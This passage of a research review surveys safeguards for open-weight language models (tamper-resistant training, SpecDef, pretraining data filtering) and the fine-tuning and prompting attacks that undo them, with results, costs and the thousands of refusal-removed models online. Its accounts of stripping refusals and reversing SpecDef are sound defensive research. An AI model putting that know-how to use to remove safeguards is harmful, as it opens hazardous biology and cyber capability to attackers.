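Most of these experiments used small models, but size alone seems to offer no protection. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families. After a stronger kind of harmful fine-tuning, the 32B and 8B Qwen models scored almost the same. None of the larger models had an added defence, so these results don't show how TAR or Booster would work at that size. TAR's developers say the computing it needs is already an obstacle to using it on larger models.

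Ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model, had no consistent effect either. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after harmful attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version. The Llama 3 chat models scored higher than their base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether defences hold when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, and an unlearning method they adapted to refusals) to four chat models. They then fine-tuned each of the 24 protected models on harmful examples at three settings, for a total of 72 attacks. Each attack made three passes through 9,000 examples, and they attacked the undefended models in the same way.

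The researchers tested every model at 21 points during the attack. They measured harmfulness as the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 requests not used in the attack, and ability as the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. A single measurement at the end could miss a model that became harmful early and then lost its ability.

All 72 attacks left the model more harmful than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most cases, harmfulness rose during the first pass, after about as much training as the undefended model needed to become harmful. The defences made the least difference on Llama-3.1-8B. At the most aggressive setting, its six protected versions ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

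The same setting produced these results on the other models:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Ability at release | Ability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

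Vaccine on Llama-2 is the clearest failure. At release, the model gave almost no useful help with harmful requests. The attack increased both its harmfulness, by 0.380, and its ability, by 0.086. Perhaps the defence had lowered the model's ability and further training restored some of it, since any fine-tuning can make a model better at answering in the expected form.

CTRAP is supposed to make a model collapse when someone trains it on harmful data. The Zephyr model became as harmful as the attacked Llama-3.1 models but lost only 0.073 in ability, a much smaller loss than CTRAP is designed to cause.

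VAA trains the model to stay safe when its weights change slightly, and focuses on the safety examples the model handles worst. On Zephyr, the defence held at all three settings. But the protected model scored 0.425 for ability before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, so the defence had removed more than a third of the score. Guessing earns about a quarter of the marks on most of these questions, so the real loss of ability is larger. A developer who released this model would give legitimate users, as well as attackers, a less capable model.

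VAA worked differently on Qwen3. The model temporarily became harmful, but its ability fell to about the level of guessing. An attacker would have little use for the final version but might get more from an earlier checkpoint.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, so small differences between defences mean little. They also used the same ability tests to choose settings for some defences and to report results, and their unlearning method was designed for biology, not refusals. These weaknesses make it hard to rank the defences, but they can't explain why harmfulness rose in all 72 attacks. VAA's result on Zephyr is less certain, because a longer attack might have succeeded.

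#### One score for safety and ability

Other researchers have tried to combine the whole course of an attack into one number. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, fine-tuned eleven models on hazardous text for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each test they calculated

score = (1 − WMDP biology accuracy) × general accuracy

and then averaged the scores over the attack. Multiplying means that a model can't score well by being safe but useless. Llama-3-8B with LAT scored 0.321, with rerouting 0.297, and with TAR about 0.15. An undefended Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316, so neither LAT nor rerouting gave a convincing advantage. Each test used only 100 questions, too few to separate 0.321 from 0.316.

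TAR's average safety score was 0.917, so the model answered only about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Its general accuracy was 14%. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would have done better by guessing, so this one must often have failed to give a usable answer. The combined score correctly ranks it last, but doesn't show whether a low-ranked model is dangerous or broken, as separate scores for safety and ability would.

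### Making training break down

All the defences in these tests came from trial and error, without a proof that they would slow an attacker. Rosati, who had also led the work on RepNoise, tried to supply such a proof with Zeng and colleagues in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), increases the curvature of the loss so much that ordinary fine-tuning becomes unstable.

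The idea is easiest to see in a bowl-shaped loss with curvature L. If x is the distance from the bottom and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of each step, one step of training changes x to

(1 − ηL)x

With L = 1 and η = 1, a single step reaches the bottom. With L = 10,000 and the same η, the step overshoots to −9,999x, and the next one overshoots further. The attacker has to reduce η to about 1/10,000. If the curvature in another direction is still 1, each step covers 0.01% of the remaining distance in that direction, and halving the distance takes about 6,900 steps. With a large enough L, the steps become so small that rounding erases them.

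SpecDef creates this curvature without changing the model's answers. It multiplies the largest singular values of some weight matrices by a constant α, and adds a layer next to each one to cancel the change. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2. With α = 10,000, the altered model multiplies by 20,000 and then by 0.0001, which gives the same output. A training step that adds 0.0001 to the second multiplier would double the output, whereas adding 0.0001 to the original 2 would change it by 0.005%.

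Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the maximum curvature of the whole loss, and this bound grows with the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix. The bound is useful only if the matrix's main directions align reasonably well with those of the surrounding parts of the network. Otherwise, the developer may need to alter more layers or more singular values.

#### Relearning biology

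The researchers compared SpecDef with ten earlier methods on WMDP biology. They fine-tuned each protected model at five settings and counted the steps until its score passed 60%. The table gives the average for the setting at which each method failed fastest:

| Method | WMDP biology before | Fewest steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 |
| Rerouting | 25.1% | 23 |
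| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef | 20.4% | Not reached |

Of the earlier methods, filtering the training data held up longest, at 126 steps. Even the undefended model started below 60%, so reaching that score took more than recovering what the defence had suppressed. Some of the improvement probably came from the model getting better at answering this kind of question.

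The results depended heavily on the fine-tuning setting. At the gentlest setting, TAR still scored only 31% after 510 steps, and RepNoise scored 47%. Someone who tested TAR only at that setting would have concluded that it resisted further fine-tuning.

With α at 10,000, every attempt to retrain the SpecDef model broke down within about ten steps, and the model's WMDP score ended at or below chance. Rosati and colleagues count a breakdown as a success for the defense because it leaves the attacker with a useless model. Three training methods that adapt to curvature also failed to overcome SpecDef once α was large enough. SpecDef itself changed scores on standard tests of general ability by about one point or less.

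Refusals needed a larger α. With α at 10,000, harmful fine-tuning at the gentlest setting still reached an average harmfulness of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, while at 1,000,000 every attack ended below 0.05. Too small an increase can even help the attacker. At the gentlest setting, raising α from 1 (no change) to 1,000 cut the average length of an attack from 293 steps to 33, although at least one run broke down.

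SpecDef also blocks harmless training. A hospital adapting the model to its own records would face the same instability as an attacker, so the method fails one of the four conditions that the RepNoise paper set for a good defence. Rosati and colleagues hope that future versions can restrict the effect to particular kinds of data.

### What the theory rules out

SpecDef works against people who fine-tune a model in the usual way, but Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands SpecDef can undo it with a predictable amount of resources.

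The researchers first show that a defence can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. This assumes that the model's inputs are bounded, that the other parts of the network do not greatly amplify what passes through them, and that the first two derivatives of those parts are similarly limited. The proof covers a simple network of successive layers, and they extend it to modern language models under further assumptions.

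The second result gives the attacker's cost. If the largest singular value of any weight matrix is M, an attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by making the model at most about k times larger. Take M = 1,000,000. A model twice the size brings the value down to 1,000, one three times the size to 100, and one six times the size to 10. The defender can raise M to a billion at almost no cost, but the attacker then needs a model nine times the size instead of six to get back to 10. The attacker's cost therefore grows only with the logarithm of M.

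Experiments by Rosati and colleagues support this. They applied SpecDef to all the layers of a model with 360 million parameters, which more than doubled its size. Undoing it made the model larger again, by about 4 times at α = 100,000, 6 times at a million and 10 times at ten million. At ten million, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases are manageable for a small model. For a model that already needs many large GPUs, they could put the attack out of reach of an individual, but not of a government or a well-funded group.

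Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing down training cannot make open weights secure. Their theorems support this only for defences that work by raising curvature. The researchers rule out other ways of slowing training, such as trapping it in a bad solution or hiding the gradient, with arguments from earlier research. They also report that methods which flatten the loss are even easier to defeat, but this was nine months before the release of BECON, which combines flatness with uneven curvature. The theorems also don't apply to a model that never learned the dangerous material, because the attacker then has to supply the knowledge as well as the training.

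### Delay, cost and permanence

A model that anyone can modify can't be expected to stay protected permanently, and the protection may last only a short time. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, current methods can be undone in a few minutes with dozens of training examples. A delay that short stops only people who would undo a safeguard by accident or give up after one failed attempt.

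Qi and colleagues suggest rating models the way safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know exactly what the rating covers, though the safe may fail against other tools or longer attempts. A comparable rating for a model would specify what kinds of training, how much computing power and what data an attacker may use.

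The comparison with safes fails in one respect, because opening one safe leaves the others closed, while the first person to undo a model's safeguard can publish the result for everyone. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open-weight language models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. To delay misuse, a safeguard therefore has to stop the most capable person willing to share the result, not the average attacker. A weakness found after release is also permanent, which is one reason Tamirisa and colleagues regard tamper resistance as a supplement to other measures.

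The total resources an attack requires are a better measure of resistance than the number of training steps, because an attacker may also need scarce data, expertise in training, or a much larger machine. More computing power doesn't solve all of these problems. None of the outside tests measured everything an attacker would need. Their step counts show that the training itself takes little computing power, but not how hard it would be for a novice to find suitable data or work out why a run had failed.

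A defence can meet the more modest goal of protecting against accidents without stopping a determined attacker. The tuned version of Booster did well against a short attack with few harmful examples, and SpecDef might stop a careless user from removing the refusals through further training. Qi and colleagues consider such protection worthwhile as long as developers don't present it as security.

The failures above suggest how to test a developer's claims. Repeating each attack with different random seeds would have exposed the weakness in RepNoise. For a claim about security, the worst result matters more than the average. Attacks should include LoRA as well as full fine-tuning, cover a range of settings, and exploit how the particular defence works. Researchers should also attack an undefended model the same way, because a low score after an attack may only mean that the attack was weak.

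Zloczower and colleagues recommend running the attack for much longer than the attacks used to build the defence. They cite a rule from research on image classifiers that an attack should be long enough that doubling its length would not make it more successful, because few attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. Researchers should also measure the model's ability throughout the attack, using tests that require written answers as well as multiple choice. They should test harmless fine-tuning separately, to see whether the model can still learn and whether the safeguard survives.

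Few developers run such tests before release. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for leading open-weight models, gpt-oss was the only one they knew of whose developer had published the results of deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Testing fine-tuning alone is also not enough, since *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that people can bypass such safeguards without any training, by using prompts or changing the model's internal activity.

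## What else can a developer do before releasing weights?

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training both try to suppress something a model has already learned. A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is little for fine-tuning to restore. The developer can also assume that someone will remove every safeguard, and measure how dangerous the model would be without them before releasing it.

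### Leaving the material out

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues had to find text related to biological threats among about 410 million documents. Running a classifier on all of them would have taken a lot of computation, so they began with a word search. They used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology, then kept the 6,178 terms that seemed specific to the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. The researchers ran a small classifier on the rest and discarded those it rated as hazardous.

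On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the word search flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier identifies these harmless documents so the developer can keep them. A stricter developer can skip the classifier and discard everything the word search flags.

O'Brien and colleagues tried both approaches. Their strong filter used the word search alone and removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage on higher-quality text. Their weak filter differed only in the final stage, where it added the classifier and removed 5%. Filtering added only 0.8% to the computing needed for training, even when they ran the classifier in both stages.

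The larger drawback of filtering is that it can't be added to a finished model. Each of these 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 15,600 GPU-hours to train on 550 billion tokens, whereas adding circuit breakers to an existing model of similar size takes minutes.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
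| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

In the third row, the model rates each of the four possible answers without the others in the prompt, so it has fewer clues for guessing. Both filtered models scored close to chance on this version. They did better on the full test partly because many of its questions give the answer away. Filtering hardly changed general ability, but the models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology.

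#### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Researchers at Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on MMLU, prose or code. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

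(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, so there wasn't much to remove. The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second check on documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. They left testing whether filtering survives fine-tuning to future work.

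Removing only some of the hazardous text from the training data may achieve nothing. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out some hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without that halving. With refusals removed from both models, they did about equally well on biology. This is weak evidence because the models differed in other ways too, but a model that sees a fact half as often may still learn it.

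### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, which took about 10,000 steps. Some attacks updated all the weights, and others used LoRA. They also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training. Before the attacks, filtering and circuit breaking suppressed hazardous knowledge about equally well. The filtered models resisted the attacks more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

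The difference between the filtered models and circuit breaking was even clearer after harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, which suggests that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, and a determined attacker may need fewer. The protection from filtering lasted only 126 steps at the fastest setting that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tried. O'Brien and colleagues reported the average of four attacks, so the choice of settings may explain much of the gap.

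### Filtering in protein models

A study of protein language models, published in October 2026, is less encouraging. These models learn from chains of amino acids instead of text, by filling in hidden parts of the chain. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which is useful for medicine but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers typically release the weights, and filtering is their usual safeguard.

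Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested that safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, work led partly from the UK AI Security Institute. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. They measured a model's usefulness mainly by the rank correlation between its predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements.

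The filter mainly lowered scores on viral proteins, and its effect was larger in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, while the score on other proteins rose by about 0.23 in both cases. But most of the loss on viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses, and scores for some other families barely changed.

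Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins that had been filtered out. At every size, the models could again predict hidden amino acids in viral proteins as well as the unfiltered models. Their average score on mutations also recovered, though not their score on every test. Computing for the largest model would cost between $47 and $79. The models became slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was tiny compared with what they regained.

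Larger models needed more compute to recover. The largest had 20 times as many parameters as a 150-million-parameter model and, on one measure, needed at least 30 times as much compute. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute required could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model of each size with each filter, so the trend is uncertain.

Filtered models may also retain harmful knowledge that their outputs don't reveal. Scale AI describes joint research on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded data on dangerous pathogens from its training set. The research found that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it.

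### Why one filter looks more durable than the other

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maiwald and colleagues calculated the cost of the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models. The four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs. A single run that changes all the weights needs roughly 10 GPU-hours, or about $50 at $5 per GPU-hour. Undoing either filter therefore takes less than $100 of computing.

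O'Brien and colleagues called their filter durable because they compared it with safeguards added after training, whereas Maiwald and colleagues asked what was within an attacker's means. The protein filter wasn't obviously weaker when measured by amount of data, since recovery took up to 1.4 billion tokens in the protein models, compared with 305 million in the attack on the language models.

The more important difference is where the data comes from. Most viral protein sequences are in public databases, and Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of finding them in their estimate. An attacker who wants to restore a language model's knowledge needs text that teaches the subject. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection that Li and colleagues had already assembled for research. They estimate that building something comparable could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert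 time, and that genuinely dangerous material would be harder still to assemble. However, nobody knows how good the data has to be, and if a mediocre collection works nearly as well, the main obstacle disappears.

A filter should therefore last longest when the material it removes is hard to find elsewhere. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a particular family of viruses to predict its proteins well, and learned little about it from other families. They see this as a reason to control access to sensitive data as well as to models. Such controls would work better for data that isn't public yet, since people already have copies of the rest.

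### Why a user can supply what is missing

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning certain facts, but it is designed to preserve the model's ability to read and reason. So the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A filter that prevented this would have to make the model bad at reading biology in general.

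Circuit breaking can cover this gap because it disrupts the model's handling of hazardous text, wherever that text comes from. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to their filtered models, the models failed the same questions even when the prompt included the abstract. The combination was also more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to changes to the model's internal activity.

But no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the passage, because fine-tuning can undo the circuit breaking and the passage replaces the missing knowledge. Combining the defences helps most against people who try only one of these attacks. O'Brien and colleagues note, however, that the model gives limited help to someone who has to find the right passages first, since they could read the passages themselves.

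This weakness can be useful when a model stays on the provider's servers. The provider could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for researchers it trusts. With open weights, a user can connect any database they like.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the filtered-out information with false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite hazardous papers with incorrect facts, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that text resembling biology writing made the models better at guessing.

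#### What filtering can't remove

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without toxic text and later taught to refuse were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness or compliance from almost any text.

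That would make cybersecurity a difficult case. None of these studies filtered out material on hacking, and much of the relevant skill is ordinary programming, which developers want their models to have. Some of the skill doesn't come from documents. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Filtering documents won't remove what a model learns from such practice, though a developer can choose not to provide it.

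A developer can also keep the dangerous material in the training data but control where the model stores it. Maiwald and colleagues describe recent methods that confine hazardous knowledge to a small part of the weights, which the developer can delete before release. One training run then yields two models, a full version for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. Like filtering, these methods have to be applied during pretraining.

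### Testing the model an attacker could make

A developer that can't guarantee its safeguards can still test what its model could do without them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, reports on new open-weight models usually gave the share of harmful requests that the model refused. That figure describes the model as released, but anyone can change the model afterwards. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned its larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, access to specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

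OpenAI asked whether the worst version would be dangerous in itself, and whether it would add much to what people could already download. For the first question, it compared that version with its closed model o3, because it had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. For the second, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

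OpenAI cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing the model's general ability. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but on most tests another open-weight model already came close to gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

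The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and no version of the model beat o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the hardest hacking-contest problems. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

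#### How the results affected the release

According to the OpenAI model card, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights. METR (2025) reviewed the method as an outside party but did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become. This doesn't threaten the study's conclusion, because it would make gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. The more serious weaknesses are that the training data was small and left out many skills, the tools were simple, and OpenAI did not try restoring the biology documents it had filtered out. A test like this shows what one team achieved with the methods it had at the time,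 but the weights remain available as those methods improve.

If developers only compare each model with its predecessors, every release can pass because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, and the total increase can still be large. OpenAI acknowledges this and says developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. It expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach "High".

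### Releases in 2026

Open-weight models have become much more capable since then. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its cybersecurity skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, and its performance on safeguards and security was mixed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Developers who found that a new model was no worse than o3 would now learn little about how it compares with the alternatives.

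In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Axios, Z.ai would use the two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and only selected security partners would have access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

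A delay gives defenders a chance to use the model before attackers can, but two weeks is a short time to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, and both companies can keep that rule for as long as they host the models. A developer that intends to publish the weights can restrict access only until it publishes them.

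Benchmark scores such as Z.ai's measure a model before anyone tampers with it, unlike OpenAI's worst-case study. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, tested GLM-5.3 in September, when its weights were already public. The model produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once Anthropic had removed its safety restrictions.

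### Modified models in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one. Stokel-Walker, writing for the news site Transformer, found that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their guardrails removed. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a similar figure of over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. It attributes the growth to a recent technique that removes a model's ability to refuse by altering its weights.

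These figures count uploads and don't show how many people use the models, how well the models work or what people do with them. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that such a model simply answers questions, and that removing its guardrails doesn't mean anyone will use it for harm. Researchers need such models too, as OpenAI's study shows. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says that a criminal who can remove safeguards is a smaller problem than a platform that makes the resulting model available to everybody.

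Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. That rule depends on what a model is designed for, and an unrestricted model has no single purpose. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. It left up other models with similar descriptions and did not explain why.

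### Is it worth raising the cost?

Casper and colleagues defend tamper resistance because it makes misuse harder, even though it can't make misuse impossible. O'Brien and colleagues, who include Casper, argue for combining several imperfect safeguards. Filtering training data holds up best against fine-tuning, and circuit breaking covers some of what filtering misses. Because the safeguards' success also depends on the attacker's resources and goals, O'Brien and colleagues want developers and others to monitor how people use and modify models after release. Filtering is the easiest safeguard to justify because it adds less than 1% to the computing for a training run and had little measurable effect on general ability.

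Sceptics reply that a small cost stops almost nobody. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It recommends that they put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and private computer systems. The falling cost of removing safeguards and the thousands of modified models already online support this view.

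The sceptical argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and each repair protects a system from every attacker who relies on that flaw. Biology has no equivalent of a software update that can reach everyone within days, so keeping knowledge scarce is more useful there. Filtering also works best on that kind of knowledge. OpenAI still called for more investment in protecting society from both biological and cyber threats, because it did not expect safeguards inside the model to be enough.

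Making a safeguard harder to remove can also delay misuse. If open-weight models reach a given level of hacking skill 4 to 7 months after closed ones, a safeguard that held for a few more months would give defenders considerably longer to prepare. No published safeguard has reliably held for that long against someone who has the weights and suitable data. If the worst-case version of a model would be too dangerous, the developer's remaining option is to keep the weights private. Maiwald and colleagues suggest this may be necessary for some biological models.
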